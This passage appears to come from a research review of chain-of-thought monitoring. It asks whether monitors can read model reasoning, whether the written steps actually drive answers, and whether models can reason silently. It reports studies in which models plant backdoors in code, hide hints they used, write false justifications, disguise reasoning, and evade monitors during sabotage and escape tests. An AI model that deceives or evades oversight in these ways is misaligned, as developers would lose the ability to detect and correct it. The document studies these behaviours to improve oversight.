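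A model is the reader most familiar with its own habits. When it learns through reinforcement learning to merge two steps into one, as in Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter-rewriting experiment, the result may be hard for an outsider to follow but would be routine for a second copy of the model. Anwar and colleagues show that the information gap disappears if the monitor uses the model's own predictions of its output. They use this to explain Stickland and Korbak's earlier finding that a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor. However, a developer who distrusts a model also has reason to distrust its assessment of itself.

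Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models have little ability to reason in code. They point to monitors that failed because a misleading justification distracted them or because the text contained instructions that hijacked them. Shared procedures don't protect against either failure, and a familiar-sounding justification may be more persuasive. So premise 2 could be true and explain why monitors can read today's reasoning, but have little to do with the mistakes monitors now make.

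### When a predictor is surprised

If familiar reasoning is easy to follow, another model should be able to predict much of what comes next. In *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tried to use this predictability to detect reasoning that a model had left out of its chain of thought. They expected a skipped step to make the next step harder to predict.

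They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve 473 programming problems honestly, and again under instructions to plant a back door, a secret input that makes the program return a wrong answer. After discarding attempts in which the model failed to scheme, they were left with 315 chains of thought that discussed the back door openly. To imitate hidden reasoning, they deleted random snippets from both the honest and the scheming texts. They also made a version of the scheming texts without the passages that mentioned the back door or the secret task, which removed about a quarter of the average text.

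A smaller model, QwQ-32B, then tried to predict each text in two ways. In the cheaper method, it assigned a probability p to each of the N tokens, and the researchers calculated its perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A predictor that gives every token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. In the other method, the predictor wrote the next sentence and Claude judged whether it captured the point of the actual next sentence.

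The sentence method separated honest texts with random deletions from intact ones almost perfectly. Censored texts, which had the scheming removed, were harder to tell from honest ones. Perplexity did little better than chance on them, but the sentence method scored 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means the predictor would do better on a randomly chosen honest text than on a randomly chosen censored one about 92% of the time.

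This looks less promising when the censored texts are compared with the originals. The intact scheming texts, which discussed the back door openly, were the hardest to predict. Their average perplexity was 20% higher than that of the honest texts, with the censored texts in between, and the sentence method put the three groups in the same order. A third model, Qwen3-8B, read whole texts and judged whether any steps were missing. It said yes for 13% of the intact honest texts and 52% of the intact scheming ones. Censoring the scheming texts changed the 52% figure by only 2 percentage points.

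So surprise was a better sign of unusual content than of hidden reasoning. Part of the reason may be that the predictor was never given the instruction to plant a back door. Ivanova and colleagues also suggest that small models rarely scheme, so they would assign scheming a low probability in other models' text. A sentence announcing a back door can be surprising and still be among the easiest for an ordinary monitor to understand and flag.

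Premise 2 therefore needs refining. If a monitor could predict the entire chain of thought from the prompt, reading it would give the monitor no new information, and the mutual information would be zero. In the example with the four kinds of output, the English plan is useful because the monitor could not predict which plan it would read. A familiar language helps a monitor when the model can write unexpected things in it. Familiar methods help to the extent that they let the monitor fill in what the model leaves out.

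A surprise detector would also raise false alarms about honest reasoning that was original. It is hard to judge how often from this experiment, because it used only simple programming problems and its thresholds were chosen after the results were in. Deletions are also a crude substitute for real hidden reasoning, as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge. A model that hid a step might still write smooth text.

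A more direct test of the premise would vary the method and keep the mistake the same. Researchers could write two solutions to 47 × 36, one using partial products and the other the difference of squares, put the same error in the final addition or subtraction of each, and see in which solution monitors catch it more often. With enough problems, and solutions matched for length and difficulty, this would show whether a familiar method helps a monitor check the work or leads it to check less carefully.

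### New proofs that experts can read

Novel reasoning can be readable. Experts may struggle with some of the proofs that AI systems have recently found for open problems, but the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is an encouraging example of one they can follow.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial takes bits (each 0 or 1) as inputs, keeps its value between 0 and 1, and varies appreciably, then at least one bit has a sizeable influence. How large the influence must be depends only on how much the polynomial varies and on its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. In f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, an example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), flipping x₄ always changes the value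 by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The bits x₁ and x₂ each have an influence of 0.02, and x₃ has an influence of 0.01.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof in early November 2026. The research system it used ran a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. According to PSI, the proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read it and told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work" and combines them "in a rather magical way". They soon had an exposition for other experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, called it beautiful-looking but had not yet understood the proof.

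The proof as a whole was new, but specialists could follow it because they knew the techniques it combined. This supports the mechanism behind premise 2, but it undermines the simple view that familiar reasoning is readable and novel reasoning is not. Readability also depends heavily on the reader, since even one of the people who posed the conjecture no longer considered himself an expert on it.

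The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October was also certified by Lean, but it got a very different reception. The conjecture implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, it is computationally intractable to improve even slightly on the approximations that a standard technique gives. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She complained about the writing, which included irrelevant citations and used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She also complained about the method, which relies on a new recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". It is hard to know how much the writing and the method each contributed to the difficulty.

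When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model about a central component of the proof, the model's answer combined statements from all over the paper. The paper therefore contained at least some of what she needed, but in a form that an AI reader could extract more easily than a human expert could. The proof later became accessible to people too. Moshkovitz gave a talk on it, which Aaronson (2026) wrote about in *Podcast about the Topic* by the end of the month.

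Length can also make reasoning hard to read. Later in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the Lean proof as 17.4 million lines. Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need 201 days. For National Public Radio, Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution to a century-old math*, asked whether anyone would ever understand it. Lean proofs have excellent coverage, because Lean rejects any gap, and many people and models know the notation. Yet a person may be able to follow every line and still not understand why the theorem is true.

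### The reasoning behind a proof

A CoT monitor reads the model's working, which is usually very different from the finished proof. A model could reason in private shorthand and then write the proof up clearly, or the reverse. So the readability of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof is only indirect evidence about the reasoning that led to it.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced an earlier result, in which one of its internal models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had used a rescaled square grid to obtain about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and he believed that no arrangement could do much better. The extra term in that exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, whereas the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI released the proof with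 an abridged version of the model's chain of thought.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, rework the proof and comment on it. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, and an obvious generalisation is to use a richer number system. Will Sawin explains that this had looked unpromising because, for any one system, the natural approach gives essentially the same bound Erdős already had. The model instead used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample from a varying family of systems, but kept their complexity bounded because letting it grow is "very scary" and often doesn't work.

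Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes measuring how far a proof lies from what experts know by the shortest set of hints from which they could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, experts could find them by trying all 2^k possibilities, so he suggests a difficulty of roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time they would need once they had the right hints. For this proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and then "take the best known construction and generalize it". Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short because much of the theory was already in the literature. By this measure, the result was surprising, but experts could absorb it quickly. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, did not need long to convince himself that it was right.

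The mathematicians could also make sense of the chain of thought. Arul Shankar observed that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and Shankar could point to the paragraph, beginning "Suppose optimistically that", after which it worked methodically towards the proof. Alon and colleagues quote one line that is as plain as a person's own notes: "Number fields deserve a closer look".

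The chain of thought had at least one gap. The mathematicians could not tell why the model at one stage used a construction based on the number 3, when the corresponding one based on 2 is somewhat simpler to write down. They found only a passing remark that the version with 2 might have "nuisances".

This is the closest thing here to a direct look at novel reasoning in progress, and it suggests that a model can develop a new idea in terms that experts understand. But it is weak evidence about the model's own wording because, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the published version is a "rewritten summary" and OpenAI did not release the original output. The rewriting could have removed shorthand or garbled passages. Gowers saw no obvious sign that the model searches less efficiently than people do, but he wondered whether a lot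 of "actual thought" might be going on behind each written step. Even the full text could not settle that question.

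## Load-bearing steps: whether the readable text produces the answer

The third premise of the familiarity argument is that the readable text produces the model's answer or action. Researchers can't check this just by reading, so they rerun the model from the middle of its reasoning, stop it early, corrupt a step or plant a hint, and see what happens to the answer. A written step is load-bearing if it changes the model's answer or action.

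### How much one step changes the odds

Two sentences from a model's work on a competition geometry problem show why reading the text is not enough to tell which steps produce the answer. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and checked again. About eighty steps later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checks. The first check made no difference to the model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

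Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured such effects with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage of a step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches a particular final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same chance after the model has also written a. The check of point A therefore has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52, or 0.42. The final answer can be the correct one, but Du and colleagues mostly used the answer the model had originally given, because they wanted to know what drove its behaviour, including its mistakes.

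To estimate these chances, Du and colleagues had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer. These estimates are noisy enough that comparing two neighbouring points would reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. The researchers therefore assumed that the chance stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool all the continuations within a stretch. They counted a step as load-bearing (their word is "consequential") if there was at least a 95% probability that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points in either direction. The method tends to credit a gradual climb to a single step, but at most 13% of responses in any setting showed signs of a gradual climb.

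They applied this to Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, using 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets, ranging from the school word problems of GSM8K to AIME, a difficult American competition. Load-bearing steps were rare. For the smallest model, about 2% of steps qualified when its long "thinking mode" was off, and fewer when it was on. With thinking mode off, steps that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work qualified most often in correct responses. In wrong responses, the step that announced the final answer qualified most often, which suggests that the model tended to invent an answer at the end instead of building towards it.

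A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model always works out 47 × 36 by partial products and always gets 1692. Its chance of success is 100% before the first line and after every line, so each line has an advantage of 0. Yet the model might fail if it had to answer immediately. Du and colleagues make this point about logic problems, where a model may need to evaluate part of an expression, but the step has no advantage because the model would reliably do it in any continuation.

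Turning thinking mode on raised the share of responses in which the correct answer was the likely outcome at every step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins", but V(s) takes account of all the reasoning the model is about to write. A model that had solved nothing at the outset but could reliably reason its way to the answer would produce the same pattern.

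### Finding the steps that matter

If the text showed which steps were load-bearing, an AI judge should be able to pick them out. Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models the written responses and asked them to rate each step's effect on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger judges beat chance, but not by much. On a standard measure of how well a ranking finds rare items, the best judge reached about a ninth of the attainable score. (The attainable score is itself below perfect, because the resampling estimates are noisy.)

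Training the judges on the resampling results helped mainly with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% were load-bearing when the response ended in a wrong answer, close to the attainable 61–62%. When the response ended in a right answer, only 8–16% were, although about 72% was attainable. A random choice would have given about 2%. The judges may have done well on wrong answers partly by picking the step that states the answer, which is often load-bearing and easy to spot. Du and colleagues also suggest that a blunder may be easier to recognise than the insight that makes a solution work.

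A monitor looking for cheating can still notice a plan to skip the tests without knowing which sentence decided the outcome. The problem is more serious for a developer who wants to use the text to explain why a model reached a conclusion, or to decide which step to correct. A reader can find every step easy to follow, as premise 2 requires, and still be unable to tell whether premise 3 holds.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

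A model may also keep writing after it has, in effect, made up its mind. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as the models worked on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- **Probe.** A small classifier, trained for the purpose, reads the answer from the model's activations.
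- **Forced answer.** The researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model choose at once.
- **Monitor.** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text so far and names the answer that the model has indicated, or reports that there isn't one yet.

If the probe and the forced answer are right well before the monitor is, the model has an answer that its text has not revealed. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

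The researchers found a lot of performative reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall. The probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The researchers also measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the text grew, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning seems to have been performative even on the difficult questions.

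One question asked what "New World Order" meant. As soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read it, the probe gave over 90% probability to the answer the model eventually chose. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

The size of the model mattered too, because the small model had to work through questions that the large one could answer almost at once. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could read the answer early from the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights). For a version with 1.5 billion weights, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

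Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models once the probe's confidence was high enough. This cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on the easier questions therefore did little to improve the answers.

That does not make all of it performative. Checking an answer can be useful even if the check usually confirms it. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 had reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. It then noticed that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. More generally, backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared about half as often per step in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout, which suggests that the models do not write them only for show. However, there was no consistent order, as the activations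 sometimes shifted before the model wrote that it was reconsidering and sometimes afterwards.

The training offers a simple explanation for the surplus text. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so it favours relevant and mostly accurate reasoning. It does not reward the model for stating its conclusion promptly or for stopping once it has one.

### Following a corrupted step

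Another way to test whether the text produces the answer is to put an error in it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the text was load-bearing, the error should have carried through to the answer.

For Gemma-2-9B, how often it did depended heavily on the task:

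| Question set | Accuracy before corruption | Wrong answers after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The sets needed different kinds of corruption, so Jia and Mu also made like-for-like comparisons. Changing a number in the reasoning led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on long arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, where every subject had the same format and types of corruption, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend across the three sets.

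The continuations that ended in wrong answers repeated more of the corrupted material than those that ignored it. This suggests that the error itself caused many of the wrong answers, rather than the disturbance alone, which might be enough to make a model near the limit of its ability go wrong. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because when human annotators checked a small sample of the supposed errors, they found that the model had ignored the corruption in 40% of them.

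The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B behaved differently. It gave a wrong answer after only 5.1% of corruptions on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although it was the least accurate of the three models on two of these sets. Jia and Mu think that its training taught it to check its work. If so, a low rate of carried errors could mean either that the model ignored the text or that it read the text closely enough to catch the mistake. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with an AI judge, but the split depended so much on the judge's instructions that only the rate of wrong answers is dependable.

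### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used hints to try to influence models' answers, then checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the hints. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or metadata that happened to include an answer. Others were meant to be more worrying. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use it. Some hints pointed to the right answer and some to a wrong one.

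The researchers first made sure that the models were using the hints. In one example, Claude answered D, then switched to C when the metadata pointed to C, and wrote a chain of thought that never mentioned the metadata. Across all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of worrying hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. The models also mentioned the hint less often, on average, when the question was harder.

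Anthropic then tried to raise these rates by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its reasoning. The rates rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

In a final experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test environments they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote a false justification instead. On a medical question, for example, a model might argue at length that fish increases the risk of cancer.

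Anthropic lists several reasons not to generalise too far. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are unlike real work, and the models could answer these questions without a chain of thought. A task that requires a chain of thought might make models write out more of their true reasoning.

### Why harder questions seem to point both ways

On harder questions, the text had more influence on the answer in three of these experiments, but in Anthropic's it was less likely to mention the hint. The experiments measured different things:

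| Experiment | What it measures | Result on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling (Du and colleagues) | Whether a step changes the odds of the final answer | More responses contain a load-bearing step |
| Early prediction (Boppana and colleagues) | Whether the model has an answer before its text reveals one | The answer emerges more nearly in step with the text |
| Corruption (Jia and Mu) | Whether an error in the text carries through to the answer | Errors carry through more often |
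| Hints (Anthropic) | Whether the text mentions a known influence on the answer | The text mentions the hint less often |

Reasoning text can affect a model's answer without revealing what led the model to write it. Suppose a model would answer D without a hint, but a hint points to C and the model writes a bad argument for C. The argument may be load-bearing, meaning that the model would return to D if someone corrupted it, but a reader still would not learn why the model argued for C. Conversely, a model may mention a hint in a sentence that has no effect on its answer because it had already settled on one.

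A hint can also make a hard question easy, because a model can take the answer to a graduate chemistry problem from the prompt instead of solving it. Du and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of real-life disputes in which readers had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one load-bearing step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. So in Anthropic's experiment, the model may have relied most on the hint, and least on its written reasoning, when the questions were hard. This explanation is tentative, because Du and colleagues used a much smaller model and a different kind of question.

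### An explanation that came afterwards

Familiar-looking text can also misdescribe the computation behind an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as it added 36 and 59 without writing any working, and found several paths running in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92 and another worked out that the last digit was 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, though it hadn't carried a 1.

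Anthropic suggests that a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from its method because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without such examples. This is a problem for the familiarity argument, because training can give the model a familiar explanation and an unfamiliar method for the same sum. A monitor would easily understand the explanation but be misled about how the model found the answer.

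However, the model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have produced the 95. The case therefore does not directly contradict premise 3, which is about text that comes before the answer. If the model had begun by writing "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later tokens could have used that line, and corrupting the 15 might have changed the total. Even then, the model might have found the 15 by a method that no textbook describes, so a written step can be load-bearing without showing how the model computed it.

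The researchers also traced some reasoning that did come before the answer. For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out an intermediate step, the square root of 64, and they found that step in the activations. For the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. In one case, the suggested answer was 4 and the model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it reported a cosine of 0.8.

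The faithful example was the easier problem, as in the hint experiments. Perhaps the answer depends more on the written steps as problems approach the limit of a model's ability, but beyond that limit the model starts to report steps it hasn't carried out. A few examples can't establish this. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so the model could have done a calculation that the researchers didn't find.

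### Hard, or just unfamiliar?

Most of these experiments compare easy questions with hard ones, and easy questions are usually more familiar too. GSM8K has been public since 2021, while the newest competition problems that Du and colleagues used date from 2026, after the release of the Qwen3 models. Du and colleagues describe GSM8K and MATH500 as easier and better attested than the AIME problems, and say they expected reasoning to matter less on easy problems "or potentially those included in training".

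The other experiments have the same problem. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and a model can more easily recall a fact that appeared often in training. Boppana and colleagues think the largest model's early answers probably reflect how much knowledge it has stored. Jia and Mu define difficulty by the model's own accuracy, and they acknowledge that this definition may partly capture how often the material appeared in training.

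The text might matter less on GSM8K because the problems are short, or because the model has practised them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need problems that are hard but familiar, or easy but unfamiliar. Multiplying two random twenty-digit numbers takes many steps by a well-known method. A two-step problem with newly invented operations is short, but the model has never seen anything quite like it. The written steps should be more load-bearing in the multiplication if length matters, and in the problem with invented operations if familiarity matters. None of these studies varied familiarity while holding difficulty fixed.

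The long expressions in Jia and Mu's arithmetic test used only ordinary operations, which must have been common in Gemma's training data, yet changing one number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. So text can be load-bearing even when the method is familiar. But the particular expressions were probably new to the model, while the GSM8K problems may not have been. Familiarity with the problems could therefore explain some of the difference between the two tasks, even if familiarity with the method does not.

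Researchers running a controlled experiment would have to decide what "equally difficult" means. They could invent some operations, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did in their study of strategies, and give one copy of a model far more practice with them than another. On problems of the same length, the practised copy would be more accurate, so the problems would be easier for it. Giving it longer problems could equalise the accuracy, but the two copies would then be solving problems of different lengths. Comparing the copies both at equal length and at equal accuracy would show whether practice makes written steps less load-bearing only by making problems easier, or also in some other way.

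Whatever the answer, the premises are in tension. If practice makes problems easy, and models rely less on their text for easy problems, then premise 3 is weakest for the routine reasoning that premises 1 and 2 describe best. Boppana and colleagues' comparison of model sizes suggests this will apply to more tasks as models improve. All the models in these experiments are much less capable than today's best, which presumably find many more questions easy.

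### Useful to a monitor, or faithful to the model

Jia and Mu argue that on easy tasks a monitor learns nothing from the chain of thought because the model doesn't use it, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can step in. The claim about easy tasks is too strong, because text that has no effect on what a model does can still reveal what it will do, as the "fudge" remark from Baker and colleagues' coding model may have done.

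METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar reply to the hint experiments. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that developers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But METR's experiments suggested that the text might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into a general rule. Evidence that the text reflects a model's computation does not establish that a monitor can use the text, or vice versa. The paper supports each direction with a case study.

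In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers identified a direction in its activations associated with writing that it had found a flaw. Suppressing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated step was connected to the answer, though the result was borderline significant.

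A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. The jury unanimously accepted this. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen as described.

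The jury had all the information it needed, and at least one human expert with the same material did better. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful. The failure is relevant to premise 2, because the false analysis used the standard vocabulary of a well-known type of flaw. The jury may have accepted it partly because it sounded right.

The monitor succeeded in the other case study, a hint experiment. On a small set of cases, it correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it had not. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses of the activations also failed to find a compact mechanism behind the hint's effect. Li and colleagues point out that this does not show the reasoning was unfaithful, since the mechanism could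 be spread across the network. The monitor's success leaves open whether the reasoning was faithful.

They propose that researchers who claim a chain of thought supports oversight should list every link the claim depends on, from computation to text to verdict, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, Baker and colleagues' 95% catch rate supports the link from the text and actions to the monitor's verdict. Baker and colleagues say the model revealed its plans because writing down the thought of skipping tests makes it more likely to skip them. That explanation concerns a different link, from the text to the action.

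Resampling could test that explanation. Researchers would redefine V(s) as the chance that the model ends up cheating, and estimate it just before and just after the sentence in which the model considers skipping the tests. A large jump would mean that the sentence was load-bearing. If the chance was already close to 100% before the sentence, they would also have to delete the sentence and stop the model from writing anything equivalent, because a model that always writes down its plan before cheating might still be able to cheat without writing it down.

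## Reasoning without text: what a model can do silently

A model that always writes down its plan before it cheats may do so out of habit, or because it can't cheat without writing. The second possibility suggests that, contrary to the familiarity hypothesis, models' reasoning is visible because they need to write it down, whether or not it is familiar. If so, developers should worry less about novel reasoning than about how much a model can do without writing anything.

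### Why writing extends a model's reach

A Transformer makes one pass up its stack of layers for each token, and it can bring a result back to the bottom only by writing it down. A layer can draw on what the model worked out at earlier tokens, but only on results from further down the stack. However long the prompt is, no chain of dependent operations within one pass can therefore be longer than the stack. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens before it answers:

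longest possible chain = L × (T + 1) layers

A model with 100 layers therefore has a limit of 100 if it answers at once, and 100,100 if it first writes 1,000 tokens.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another, since a layer can do many independent calculations at once. Adding eight numbers one by one takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds (four sums, then two, then one). So the number of steps a person would write down is a poor guide to how much a model has to write.

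Text is also a narrow channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17, while the activations in the top layer consist of thousands of numbers. Anything that has to get back to the bottom layers must fit into tokens, which a monitor can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called it lucky that models reason in natural language rather than in vectors that nobody can interpret. Korbak's second reason why monitoring works is that models have difficulty suppressing information even when told to.

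### Hiding reasoning that the model needs

Emmons and others at Google DeepMind developed the necessity argument in a 2025 paper, separate from their work on legibility scores. METR, which repeated one of their experiments, explains the argument by dividing written reasoning into two kinds. If a model scores about as well when it has to answer immediately, its text is rationalisation. The model doesn't need this text, so it can leave things out or make up a justification. If the model scores much better when it can write first, the text is computation. The model would fail the task without this reasoning, so it could hide it only by disguising it in a form it could still use.

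This may explain why models so often failed to mention the hints Anthropic gave them. A model that copies an answer from the metadata doesn't need to work anything out, so its text can be pure rationalisation.

To test the argument, Emmons and others took difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions that models could answer much better with written reasoning. They told the models to solve each question while making their reasoning appear to be about one of the other subjects. Another model refined these instructions over many rounds, using transcripts of earlier attempts. The two Gemini models they tested could not evade the monitor without becoming much less accurate.

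METR found much the same with two Claude models and GPT-4o. In one transcript, Claude 4 Sonnet disguised a question about magnets with a single pole as a chemistry lab procedure. But it still needed the physics, and it named one of its quantities "ElectricFluxDivergenceLambda". GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, recognised the subject. Even the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 0.822 as a monitor, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the stronger o3 scored 0.943.

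These tests were artificial in some ways. Monitors sometimes flagged honest answers because the sciences overlap, so METR set each monitor's threshold to give about 5% false alarms. METR used disguises that had worked for a Gemini model, and disguises tuned for the tested models might have worked better. When METR turned on the Claude models' reasoning mode, the models almost always revealed the disguise by first writing out their plan for it. METR warns that a model with subtler goals, or one trained against a monitor, might not do this.

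Dhoot repeated a different part of the work with 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without admitting it, but when a hint required computation to decode, they did so at close to the baseline rate. Dhoot also found that whether a model needs to write to decode a hint depends on the model as well as the task, so a developer can't establish once and for all that a kind of task is safe to monitor.

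More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then asked it to solve one secretly during a software job and hide the answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't evade the monitor either, and it failed almost completely on some problems it could normally solve.

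So the necessity argument still held for long reasoning in one of the most capable models of 2026. The monitor had an advantage, though, because it knew to look for irrelevant mathematics. In a real plot, a model would have to write out the difficult calculations but not the intention behind them, so what it writes may look innocent. For example, a model planning to steal data could work out file sizes and transfer times without ever writing down what they were for.

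### What practice does to the need for writing

Whether a model needs to write out its steps also depends on how well it has learned the procedure. With enough practice, it may memorize the answer. It may learn to merge several steps into one, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' model did when it rewrote strings of letters. Or it may learn a method whose parts run in parallel, like the one Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Haiku using to add 36 and 59. Each change shortens the chain of dependent steps, and once the chain fits within the model's layers, the model no longer needs to write it out.

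One of OpenAI's sabotage tests offers indirect evidence for this. Researchers gave Astra a coding task in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, together with a secret side task such as disabling monitoring. In one version they gave it step-by-step instructions for the sabotage, and in the other it had to work out the steps itself. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, particularly when it had the instructions and was using little reasoning effort. The instructions left it less to work out in writing. But they came from the prompt, and a procedure learned in training might not have the same effect.

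In a similar test, in which the side task was to escape from a restricted environment, Astra could evade the monitor even without instructions. The monitor caught Astra more often when it reasoned for longer, apparently because it had more opportunities to reveal the side task.

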